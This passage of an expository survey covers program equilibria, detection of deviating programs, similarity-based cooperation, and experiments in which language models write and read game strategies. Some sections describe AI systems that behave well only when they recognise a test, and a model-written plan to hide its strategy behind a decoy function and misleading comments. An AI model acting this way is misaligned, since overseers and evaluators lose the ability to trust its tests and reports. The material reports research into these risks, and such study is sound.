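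The proof relies on the leader being able to produce the quantity that would be best under perfect observation. The signal will then be close to that quantity, so the follower's best reply will be close to what it would be without noise. The leader can therefore secure nearly the full advantage, so no equilibrium can give less. Here too, the leader has to randomise once the band is narrow enough, because the economist Giovanni Maggi had already shown that a leader whose choice is certain gets no advantage.

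### Why programs are different

In Bagwell's model, the commitment has no effect because the follower ignores the signal. A matching program can't ignore the other program's text, because its response to that text is fixed before the executor runs it. But its owner could have submitted a program that ignores the text, so this doesn't fully answer Bagwell.

In Bagwell's model, the leader moves before the follower responds and never sees the follower's rule for responding, so the follower can ignore signals without penalty. In a program game, that rule is part of the text that the other program checks. An owner whose program ignores what it reads therefore risks punishment, because the program isn't a copy of the matching program.

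*The Fragility of Commitment* shows that when followers are fully rational, a small cost of observing the leader's choice undermines commitment as much as noise does, since equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the choice were hidden. A follower who is already sure what the leader did has no reason to pay to observe it. But if programs had to pay a small fee to read each other's text, an owner would have a reason to choose one that pays, because a program that skipped the reading would have a different text and could be punished for it.

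Block and Levine (2012), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games*, analyse a similar situation in which each player chooses a code of conduct. The code determines how the player responds to signals about the other player's code, and it also affects the signals that the other player receives. They show that cooperation can then be a strict equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, even if the signals contain errors. Because the equilibrium is strict, neither player has to randomise or be indifferent. The next calculation applies their method to the matching program.

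### When a program misses a departure

Suppose Column has submitted the matching program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The *detection probability*, q, is the chance that the program detects one that differs from the expected program. For now, assume that it always recognises a true copy.

If Row also submits the matching program, Row gets 3. If Row submits a program that always defects, Column's program detects it with probability q and defects, so Row gets 1. Otherwise Column's program takes it for a copy and cooperates, so Row gets 5. Row's average payoff from switching is

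q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q.

Row has no reason to switch if 5 − 4q is at most 3, that is, if q is at least 1/2. No other altered program with the same detection probability does better, because defecting earns more than cooperating whichever action Column's program takes.

In the repeated game, the threat of permanent defection deters a player only if the discount factor d is at least 1/2. In the program game, the probability of detecting a change must also be at least 1/2, because the payoffs are weighted in the same way. A defector in the repeated game gets 5 in the first round, which has a weight of 1 − d, and 1 in all later rounds, which together have a weight of d. A defector in the program game gets 5 if the other program misses the change and 1 otherwise. A low probability of detection therefore weakens the threat of immediate punishment just as impatience weakens the threat of future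 punishment.

The detection probability needed to deter defection depends on how much a player gains by defecting. Block and Levine use payoffs of 6 for defecting alone, 5 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Defecting alone raises a player's payoff by only 1, while punishment lowers it by 4, so a detection probability of 1/5 is enough.

### When a program punishes a true copy

Suppose each matching program also has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a true copy, independently of the other. A program that flags a copy runs its punishment branch and defects. Two owners who both submit the matching program therefore face four possible outcomes.

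| What happens | Probability | Row's payoff | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither program raises a false alarm | 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 | 3 | 2.7075 |
| Only Row's program does | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 | 5 | 0.2375 |
| Only Column's program does | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 | 0 | 0 |
| Both do | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 1 | 0.0025 |

Row's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9475. A program that always defects still earns 5 − 4q, so the condition for cooperation becomes

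5 − 4q ≤ 2.9475, or q ≥ 0.513125.

If the false-alarm rate is f, the average payoff is 3 − f − f², and the required detection probability q is 1/2 + (f + f²)/4. Even when f is 20%, the payoff is 2.76 and the required q is only 0.56. The loss is small because a false alarm lowers one owner's payoff by 3 but raises the other's by 2.

In this equilibrium, both owners have submitted the matching program, so every alarm is false, and each owner could work out that a flagged program is really a copy. Bagwell's follower uses this reasoning to dismiss the signal. The matching program punishes anyway, and the owners accept some undeserved punishment to keep the deterrent.

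Levine and Pesendorfer (2001), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, found a similar loss in populations whose members mostly copy strategies already in use. If players can recognise their own strategy without error, full cooperation emerges in the long run. If recognition is imperfect, players punish each other for seeming different even though they are nearly always using the same strategy. One of their examples adds a hostile action that lowers both sides' payoffs. In this example, at some intermediate levels of accuracy, players refuse to trade with those who seem to be the same and are hostile to those who seem different. This is worse than the ordinary equilibrium, in which nobody trades or is hostile.

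### Chicken needs less detection

The match between q and d doesn't carry over directly to Chicken. If Row's program always drives on, Column's matching program either detects this and crashes, so Row gets 0, or misses it and yields, so Row gets 4. Row's average payoff is 4 − 4q, which is at most 3 if q is at least 1/4. In the repeated game, by contrast, no threat worked unless d was at least 1/3.

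The difference arises because an offender in the repeated game knows when punishment is coming and can yield, which secures a payoff of 1. Row's altered program has no information about whether Column's program has detected the alteration, so it risks a crash if it drives on. With that information, it would yield when detected and drive on otherwise. Row's average payoff would then be 4 − 3q, and the threshold would be 1/3 again. The information doesn't matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is best whether or not the alteration is detected.

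If two matching programs in Chicken each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, independently, they earn 2.945 each on average, and the required detection probability rises from 0.25 to about 0.264. They crash only when both raise a false alarm at once, which happens 1 time in 400.

### Detection and repetition together

Block and Levine also show that a few rounds of play can make up for poor detection. Suppose two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma twice and never raise false alarms. If a program flags the other at the start, it defects in both rounds. Otherwise it cooperates in the first round and copies the other's first move in the second.

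The best way to break the rule is to cooperate in the first round and defect in the last. With these payoffs, this earns 3 + 5 = 8 if the other program misses the plan and 0 + 1 = 1 if it detects it, compared with 6 for following the rule. If q is the probability of detection, the expected payoff is 8 − 7q, which is at most 6 when q is at least 2/7. A detection probability of about 29% is therefore enough to deter cheating, compared with 50% in a single round. The threshold is lower because a player who plans to defect in the last round can be punished in the first, while still cooperating.

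With Block and Levine's payoffs, the threshold falls from 1/5 for one round to 1/10 for two. For T rounds with permanent retaliation, it is 1/(4T + 2), which is less than 2.5% for ten rounds. Cooperation unravels in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, but here a small chance of detection at the start is enough to prevent that.

### What the thresholds assume

These figures are for owners who know both error rates and care only about their average payoff. An owner who especially feared a payoff of 0 would object more to false alarms.

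These figures also depend on the two programs' false alarms being independent. If a single fault made the programs flag each other at the same time, both would defect. Each owner would then get 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.9 on average, and the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma would rise to 0.525. In Chicken, a shared false alarm always causes a crash, so the average payoff would fall to 2.85.

The two error rates are also probably not independent, because both depend on how strictly a program compares texts. Suppose a program has 1,000 characters and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of arriving wrong. An exact comparison would then flag a true copy as different about 5% of the time. Tolerating a few wrong characters would prevent nearly all of these false alarms, but would also let through programs that really differ by a few characters.

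When both owners submit the matching program, they gain nothing from a detection probability above the threshold, and every false alarm lowers their combined payoff. They should therefore prefer the most tolerant comparison that still deters departures. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with programs that have only partial information about each other. More transparency generally led to more cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

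The most doubtful assumption is that every altered program is equally easy to detect. Random faults would produce a hard-to-detect program only by chance, but an owner who wants to defect will look for one. A detection rate of 90% across all possible changes doesn't protect against this if one program that always defects gets past the comparison 60% of the time. Its owner would earn 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average, more than the matching program can earn.

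## Programs that look alike and act differently

An altered program is hardest to detect when it defects but shows the other side exactly what that side expects to see. Whether such a program exists depends on how much the other side can observe.

### Why a complete text cannot be faked

Each instruction in a program has a fixed meaning, so a program whose only inputs are the two players' source texts can't act differently unless its own text is different. Column's matching program will detect the difference if it receives the whole text that the executor runs.

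An owner can fake a program only if the other side doesn't observe everything that determines the program's behaviour. Suppose Column's program saves time by comparing only the first 1,000 characters of the two programs. Row can copy those characters and add a line after them that changes the output to "defect". Column's program then cooperates, and Row gets 5.

Owners may have to accept such a gap. Duclaux and colleagues point out that outsiders can often question an AI model without seeing its internal workings, and that two agents may know little more than that they come from the same company. An owner could avoid rejecting programs that differ only trivially in their text by submitting a program that checks behaviour instead. But *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it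 will behave in a given way.

### Beliefs in place of texts

In Duclaux and colleagues' model, both owners choose from the same finite list of programs. Each program receives a *belief* about the other program instead of its text. A belief assigns each program on the list a probability that the other owner submitted it. A *transparency map* determines which belief each program produces, so an owner can influence what the other side sees only by choosing a different program.

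For example, suppose companies A and B sell programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a program can find out only which company made its opponent's program. Each company sells a program that always cooperates and a program that always defects. Company A also sells a loyal program, which cooperates with A's programs and defects against B's. Column's program receives the same belief whichever of A's three programs Row submits, and that belief gives each of the three a probability of 1/3.

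Two loyal programs cooperate with each other, and each owner gets 3. But if Row switches to A's program that always defects, Column's program still receives the same belief and cooperates, so Row gets 5.

If every program produces a belief that is certain and correct, the model reduces to the ordinary program game. At the other extreme, all programs produce the same belief, so they have nothing to respond to, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

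### Undetectable deviations

An *undetectable deviation* is a switch to a program that acts differently but gives the other side exactly the same observation. Row's switch from the loyal program is an example. A player *has undetectable deviations*, as Duclaux and colleagues define it, if such a switch is available in every situation. For every program p that the player might submit, every belief b that the player's program might receive, and every action x, the list must contain a program r that meets two conditions:

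1. r gives the other side the same belief as p does.
2. r takes action x when it receives b.

Both owners in the example have undetectable deviations, because each company sells a program for either action. In general, a player has undetectable deviations only if each belief fits at least as many programs as there are actions, which is two in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When programs can read each other's full text, each belief fits only one program, so neither player has undetectable deviations.

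Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. *Pure* means that nobody randomises. The proof begins with any pure program equilibrium:

1. Call the resulting actions a for Row and c for Column, and let x be a best response to c in the original game.
2. Row has undetectable deviations, so Row could submit another program that takes action x on the belief it receives and gives Column's program the same belief as before.
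3. Column's program would receive the same input, so it would still take action c. Row would get the payoff from playing x against c, which is the most anyone can get against c.
4. Row cannot gain by switching in an equilibrium, so a must already earn that much. Row's action is therefore a best response to Column's.
5. The same argument applies to Column, so the two actions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

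Conversely, every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game is still possible. To reach it, each owner submits a program that takes the equilibrium action whatever belief it receives. Neither owner can gain by switching programs, because the switch wouldn't change the other's action.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only mutual defection remains. In Chicken, the only pure outcomes left are those in which one driver yields and the other drives on. The executor would still run the punishment branches, but a disguised program never triggers them. Even a harsher punishment, such as wrecking the game for both sides, can't deter an owner who can switch programs without changing what the other side observes.

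The argument applies to each player separately, so it also covers the case where only Row has undetectable deviations. Row's action must then be a best response to Column's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row defects, and Column defects too rather than accept 0. In Chicken, Row will not yield if Column yields. If even one owner can fake a program, that rules out the outcome worth 3 to each player in both games.

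An even weaker condition is enough to rule out one particular equilibrium. Two loyal programs stop being an equilibrium as soon as the list contains a single defecting program that looks like them. The full definition is stronger because the theorem covers every equilibrium of every game.

### Owners who randomise

The theorem does not cover owners who choose their programs at random. Suppose Column randomises between programs that produce different beliefs. Under the definition, Row has a program that takes the right action on one of these beliefs, but that program might take a worse action on another.

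In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes no difference if every program has a lookalike that always defects, as in the example with two companies. A player who switches to the lookalike doesn't change how the other side behaves, even if that behaviour is random, and defecting always earns more than cooperating.

In Chicken, responding to the other program's maker does make a difference. Suppose two companies each sell a program for every way of responding to the other program's maker. Each owner tosses a coin to choose a company. They submit programs that make Row drive on and Column yield if both programs come from the same company, and the reverse if they don't. Every combination of companies produces one of the two pure equilibria, so neither owner wants to change an action. As in Kalai and colleagues' lottery, neither can change the odds alone.

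Each owner averages (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, compared with 2 in the equilibrium where both drivers randomise independently. No Nash equilibrium of ordinary Chicken gives this result, because the drivers would have to coordinate their actions. But the programs serve here only as a shared coin flip. They can't support mutual yielding, because either owner could submit a program that looks the same but drives on.

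### Testing a program on sample inputs

Someone who cannot read a program may still run it on sample inputs and look at the outputs. Duclaux and colleagues use this kind of testing to illustrate their theorem. If the other side sees only the test results, the program's owner can change its behaviour on every input outside the test set without anyone noticing.

Suppose Column's program tests Row's program against 1,000 sample opponents and cooperates if Row's program gives the same answers as the matching program would. Row can pass this test, or a longer one, by submitting a program that lists the sample opponents, gives the right answer for each, and defects against everybody else, including Column's actual program.

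Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, show that a long series of successful tests can be misleading. They imagine a company testing a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers don't want. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code on 1% of tasks at random, it would pass 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. After a perfect result, the chance that the assistant was misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned assistant that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them would always pass, so the chance would stay at 50% however many tests the company ran.

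A program doesn't have to be intelligent to act differently when it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode.

Testing can therefore deter an owner only if the program cannot tell the tests from the real interaction. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models read records of tests and of ordinary use and judge which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of ordinary use. The study did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

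A program game offers a way around the problem, because the real input is available in advance. Column's program can simulate Row's program on Column's own text, which is the input that Row's program will receive in the game. If both programs do this, neither simulation ever finishes, which is Howard's problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that avoid Howard's problem by sometimes acting without simulating. One such program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one cooperates outright.

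If ε is 0.01, a program that always defects gets 5 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.04. Row could still cheat with a program that could detect whether it was running in a simulation. But if the program's behaviour depends only on its text and its input, Column can learn from the simulation how it will act in the game.

### Eight programs with partial information

The theorem does not settle the many cases between full text and no information. Duclaux and colleagues explored some of them using a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating alone. The owners choose from eight programs.

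| Program | Rule when it knows the other program |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates |
| DefectBot | Always defects |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the other program would do against CooperateBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the other program would do against DefectBot |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the other program would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | Defects if the other program would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if it would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |
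| DupocBot | Cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that the other program will cooperate with it |
| CupodBot | Defects only if it finds a short enough proof that the other program will defect against it |

With partial information, a program applies its rule to each of the eight programs the other could be and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches the *caution parameter*, a fixed level that is the same for all programs. At a caution of 0.8, for example, the total must be at least 80%.

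The beliefs give more weight to programs that resemble the real one. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance in two ways. For behavioural signals, they counted how many of the eight opponents two programs would treat differently. For syntactic signals, they counted the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to its length.

*Transparency* is the share of uncertainty about the other program that a signal drawn from the belief removes on average. If eight programs are equally likely, there are 3 bits of uncertainty, since three yes-or-no questions would identify the right one. At a transparency of 0.48, the signal removes an average of 1.44 bits. That leaves 1.56 bits, about as much uncertainty as there would be with three equally likely programs.

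At a caution of 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47. When transparency is 0.48 or higher, there is an equilibrium with full cooperation. The table shows the lowest transparency, in steps of 0.01, at which Duclaux and colleagues found full cooperation.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
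| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency. To find out which equilibrium is more likely to emerge, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. At or above the threshold, every population ended up cooperating fully. Below it, populations ended up defecting, except in a few narrow ranges of transparency where behavioural signals kept them cycling between programs.

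The threshold for cooperating helps explain the sudden change at 0.48. A program with a caution of 0.8 defects if the total is 0.79 and cooperates if it is 0.80, so a tiny improvement in information can reverse its action.

The results at a caution of 1 also follow from the set-up. When transparency is less than full, every belief assigns some probability to each of the eight programs. Every program except CooperateBot would defect against at least one of the eight, so its total is always below 1 and it always defects. CooperateBot still cooperates, but its owner would do better by switching to a program that defects.

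### What the thresholds depend on

The list of programs limits the conclusions these numbers support, because it leaves out the matching program and any program designed to look like a cooperator and defect. Whenever transparency is above zero, each of the eight programs produces a different belief, so no owner can deviate undetectably. Cooperation therefore fails below the thresholds because the programs only add up probabilities, not for the reason given in the theorem. A program that knew the transparency map could work out from its belief exactly which program it was facing, even at a transparency of 0.01.

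Duclaux and colleagues tried other lists, with seven, ten and twelve programs, but only under full transparency. Full cooperation was an equilibrium with every list. Every simulated population reached it with three of the four lists, and 97.5% did with the ten-program list. That list adds two programs that each cooperate with every opponent except one, and for one of these programs the exception is DupocBot.

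The outcomes of two pairings also depend on an open question about how long certain proofs must be, and the thresholds assume one answer. Under the other answer, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency. At the higher caution levels, it also occurs at some low levels of transparency, but not at the levels in between.

The transparency measure captures how much a signal reveals, but not whether it reveals the information that matters. Suppose a signal reveals only whether the other owner has submitted one particular program out of eight. Its transparency is only 0.18, but if that program cooperates when the signal is positive and defects otherwise, both owners submitting it is an equilibrium with full cooperation.

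Suppose another signal identifies every program, except that it can't tell one cooperative program from a lookalike that defects. The signal's transparency is 0.92, but two owners can't sustain cooperation with that program, because either could switch to the lookalike undetected.

### A single similarity score

Programs can cooperate on the basis of a single number if that number changes whenever an owner's program becomes less cooperative. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) study programs that see only a score for how different they are from each other. In their main example, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each owner chooses a threshold, and their program cooperates if the score is no higher than that threshold. The score is the difference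 between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

If both owners choose a threshold of 1, the score never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate. Suppose Row lowers its threshold to 0.9 in order to defect more often. The difference is now 0.1:

- Row's program cooperates if the random amount is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time.
- Column's program cooperates if the random amount is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time.

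Column's cooperation is worth 3 to Row and Row's own defection is worth 1, so Row's average payoff is 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.9, which is less than the 3 Row was getting. Lowering the threshold further reduces Row's payoff more, and it is an equilibrium for both players to set a threshold of 1.

Column's program can't determine from the score whether Row's threshold is 0.9 or 1.1, because both differ from 1 by 0.1. But no other threshold gives the same scores as 1, so Row cannot defect more often without making Column's program defect more often too.

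Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for such scores. With a suitable score, two owners can support any outcome that gives each of them at least the minmax payoff, as they can when programs read each other's full text. The score needs only two values, 0 if both owners have submitted the expected programs and 1 otherwise. If the score is always the same, only the Nash equilibria of the original game remain. A suitable score replaces the comparison that a matching program would make itself, but it has to be computed honestly.

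Natural measures of similarity support fewer outcomes than the folk theorem allows. Oesterheld and colleagues consider symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff. They give conditions on the similarity score under which there is a unique best equilibrium for both players, with equal payoffs. That uniqueness would make it easier for the programs' owners to settle on the same equilibrium.

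Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks can learn to use a score in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, where full cooperation yields −1 and full defection yields −5. Networks that only learned to respond to each other ended up defecting in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, they first trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random networks. The networks then settled on partial cooperation in 26 of these runs, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77.

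### Scores and signals that owners can forge

An owner who can forge the score no longer has to submit a similar program. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a version in which each owner tries to make the other's program receive a score of 0, and each attempt fails with probability p. If an attempt fails, the other program receives the true score and no sign of the attempt. In their example, a program that always defects gets 4 if the forgery works and 1 if it fails and the other program defects. Its average payoff is 4 − 3p, which is no better than the 3 from mutual cooperation if p is at least 1/3. The calculation is like the one for detection probability, but p now depends on how well the score is protected.

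Owners can choose some signals freely, without having to forge them. Suppose each owner submits a label from 1 to 100 and a rule that responds to the other's label. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that both then defect in every Nash equilibrium. An owner can always keep the label and change the rule, and the other owner can't detect the change.

Biologists and economists have studied the same weakness in evolving populations. Wiseman and Yilankaya describe a population of defectors in which some mutants exchange a costly signal, a "secret handshake", and cooperate only with those who return it. These mutants do well until new mutants learn the handshake and defect anyway. A related idea in biology is the "green beard", a hypothetical gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help others who have one. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that this requires that nobody without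 the gene can grow the beard.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told each of nine language models how similar it was to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Six of the models always defected at a stated similarity of 0% and always cooperated at 100%. The similarity score was fixed before the models chose, so defecting could not change it, and by the reasoning above every model should have defected. Some of the models instead treated their own choice as evidence of what a similar player would do.

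Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which have no bearing on how a player will act. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to this score much as they did to other scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised it as noise, but when the score was 100%, one still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%. GPT 5.4 mini had defected at every similarity score from the start.

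## Programs written and read by language models

The matching program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. A language model can read an unfamiliar program and judge what it will do, which might let owners cooperate without first agreeing to use the same code. In 2025 and 2026, researchers had language models write and read programs for these games. In one experiment, the models also carried out the programs.

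### Reading code that nobody wrote to deceive

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well 12 language models could read programs before letting models play. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library, asked each model whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, and ran the programs to check the answers. In a second version of the test, they removed the comments and replaced the class names, which often reveal the strategy. In a third, they scrambled every name. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models.

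| Model | Original code | Class names replaced | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2, reasoning step by step | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

Scrambling the names had only a small effect, so the better models were mostly following the logic of the code. They did worse on programs that randomise. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably read code better.

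These scores count missed defectors and false alarms together, and owners choose which program to submit, so the scores are not detection probabilities. With all names scrambled, o4-mini was wrong about roughly 38 of the 239 programs. An owner who wanted to defect and knew which model would read the program could look for a suitable one among those 38.

The test also measures only the mistakes a reader makes when no one is trying to deceive it. Scrambled names are unhelpful but not misleading, whereas a deceptive owner could write a function called "cooperate" that defects.

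### Ten matches with rewriting in between

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two copies of Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, write the programs for the games. Each run had ten matches. Before each match, each copy described a strategy in ordinary language and then turned it into a Python program. The programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here.

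When writing a program, each copy of the model could see the code that the other had submitted for the previous match. When the programs ran, each received the other's current code, but no language model interpreted it, so a program could only search the text in whatever way its author had planned.

The second game, the Coin Game, takes place on a small grid where red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Leaving the other player's coins alone therefore counts as cooperating.

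Each author was told either to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible and without deception, or to mislead the opponent wherever that would help. The researchers ran each pairing ten times and reported payoffs rather than rates of cooperation. All three types generally scored best against a cooperative author. Selfish and deceptive authors exploited the cooperative ones, but only moderately, and the deceptive authors did not score much higher than their opponents.

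OpenAI's GPT-4o then compared each program with the opponent's previous one and, from the second match on, judged only 9.9% to be unrelated. Cooperative authors mostly wrote defences. Deceptive authors tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote feints, meaning programs designed mainly to mislead. But GPT-4o also saw the authors' private descriptions of their strategies, which the opponents did not. The number of feints therefore indicates how often authors tried to mislead, but gives little evidence of how often they succeeded.

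The researchers also simulated populations in which the more successful types of author became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative authors and populations of deceptive authors were both stable. In the Coin Game, authors who simply maximised their scores took over.

### Tit for tat as a commitment

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler from match to match. Authors inspected the opponent's code most in the first match, then mostly switched to variants of tit for tat, which respond only to moves.

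With these payoffs, tit for tat is not a credible threat when players are free to choose, but here nobody can change a program during a match. If Column's program plays tit for tat, and Row's does too except that it defects in the second round, Column's program retaliates in the third round and the two then take turns defecting. Over the last eight rounds, Column gets 4 × 5 = 20, whereas forgiving Row once would have brought 8 × 3 = 24. Column would forgive if it could step in, but it can't, so the retaliation is a binding commitment for the length of the match.

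This commitment does not deter defection in the last round. A program that cooperates nine times and then defects gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 against tit for tat, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. A program that read the other's code could deter this by punishing from the first round, as Block and Levine's programs do. An author whose program responds only to moves gives up that threat and has to retaliate in the next match instead. The study therefore combines binding threats within a match with ordinary repeated-game incentives between matches.

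### A deception that did not survive the coding

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print one deceptive author's plan and program in full, from the ninth match of a Coin Game run. The author had noticed that the opponent's program chose its target by a fixed rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next step, test each of its own moves against that prediction and pick the best. To hide this, the plan included a decoy function called "naive_greedy_move", which would look like a simple rule but do nothing important, and comments describing the program as a slightly improved version of that rule.

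The finished program contains neither the decoy nor any comments, and the loop that tries out the moves is plainly visible. The instructions for the coding stage forbade comments, which ruled out part of the plan. The program also seems to pass the two coins to its prediction in the wrong order. It predicts that the opponent will favour the blue coin, although the author's analysis correctly described a rule that favours the red one.

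Even a perfect version would have been a detectable deviation, because the opponent received the whole text, and a decoy works only on a reader who trusts names and comments.

### Cooperating without a shared text

In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Two copies of the model wrote their programs independently, and the programs played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

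The comparison of texts may not have contributed much to the result, though, because the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using a strategy such as tit for tat if the comparison was inconclusive. Nobody asked either author to exploit the other, so the experiment can't show whether the programs would have deterred someone who wanted to.

The suggested comparisons would be easy to fool. One was to treat a program of fewer than five lines as simple, and perhaps cooperate with it, but a program that always defects can be that short. Another was to count how often the words "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE" appear, but an owner could change the counts by adding lines that never run. An honest author might cause the same mistakes by accident, but they would be far more common if owners knew the rules and wrote code to exploit them.

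### Learning to respond to a readable policy

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* describes a method in which o4-mini reads one player's code and writes a best response to it, then revises that response using error messages and payoffs from trial games. The method alternates between the two players and keeps the pair of programs with the highest combined payoff. In three games where both players always receive the same payoff, it reached the best outcome almost immediately. In a harder task, where two agents had to stand next to food and pick it up together, the results remained unstable.

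None of these tasks needs a threat, because players who share every payoff have no reason to defect. The researchers justify sharing code in such settings on the grounds that nobody has an incentive to deceive. The model reads the other player's code when it writes a program, but the finished programs don't read each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to a program that can't react is to defect, so this method would lead to mutual defection.

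Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace the program with a number between −5 and 5. If a player chooses θ and the other chooses θ′, the first player cooperates with probability

σ(θ + γθ′), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The *coupling*, γ, sets how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number, and it serves the same purpose as a punishment branch.

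If both players choose 5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they almost always cooperate and get about 3 each. At a coupling of 1.5, a player who switches to −5 still cooperates 92% of the time, but the other player's cooperation falls to 8%, so the player who switched gets only about 0.3. At a coupling of 0.7, a player who switches to −4.5 cooperates only 27% of the time, while the other still cooperates 86% of the time, which raises the payoff of the player who switched to almost 4. Todorov and colleagues check the whole range of numbers and confirm that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium at 1.5 but not at 0.7.

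They also studied players who start near zero and change their numbers in small steps that raise their own payoffs. These players move towards cooperation if the coupling is above 3/7, or about 0.43. At a coupling of 0.7, learning can therefore lead them to an outcome where either player could raise its own payoff with one large change.

In these experiments the researchers fix the coupling, so the players cannot remove the punishment. In another version, the players also learn how strongly to respond. Those who started with a strong response reached cooperation, but those who started with none did not reliably reach it. Self-interested learners may therefore fail to develop a threat that would benefit them both.

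### A language model as the executor

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) uses strategies written in ordinary English instead of code. In each round, one player (the dictator) either splits 60 units equally with the other player or takes them all. Each player's strategy is a short document, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and decides what the dictator's requires. Each of nine strategies played dictator against all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

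"Mirror", which shares only with players who would share with it, came first. "Selfish", which always takes, came last, because only the strategy that shares with everybody shared with it. Deterrence is easy with these payoffs because each additional unit is worth less than the one before, so 30 units are worth 3.43 and 60 are worth 4.11. A player gains 0.68 by taking everything and loses 3.43 if the other player doesn't share. A player therefore has no reason to take rather than share with Mirror if the reader detects taking at least 20% of the time, compared with 50% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

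Two other models then read the same documents, and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Opus on 79 of the 81 decisions, while Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. They disagreed on borderline questions, such as whether a strategy counted as subsidising defectors. However, the models could agree and still be wrong, and these strategies were not written to mislead. Glass notes that misrepresenting strategies would change how the game works.

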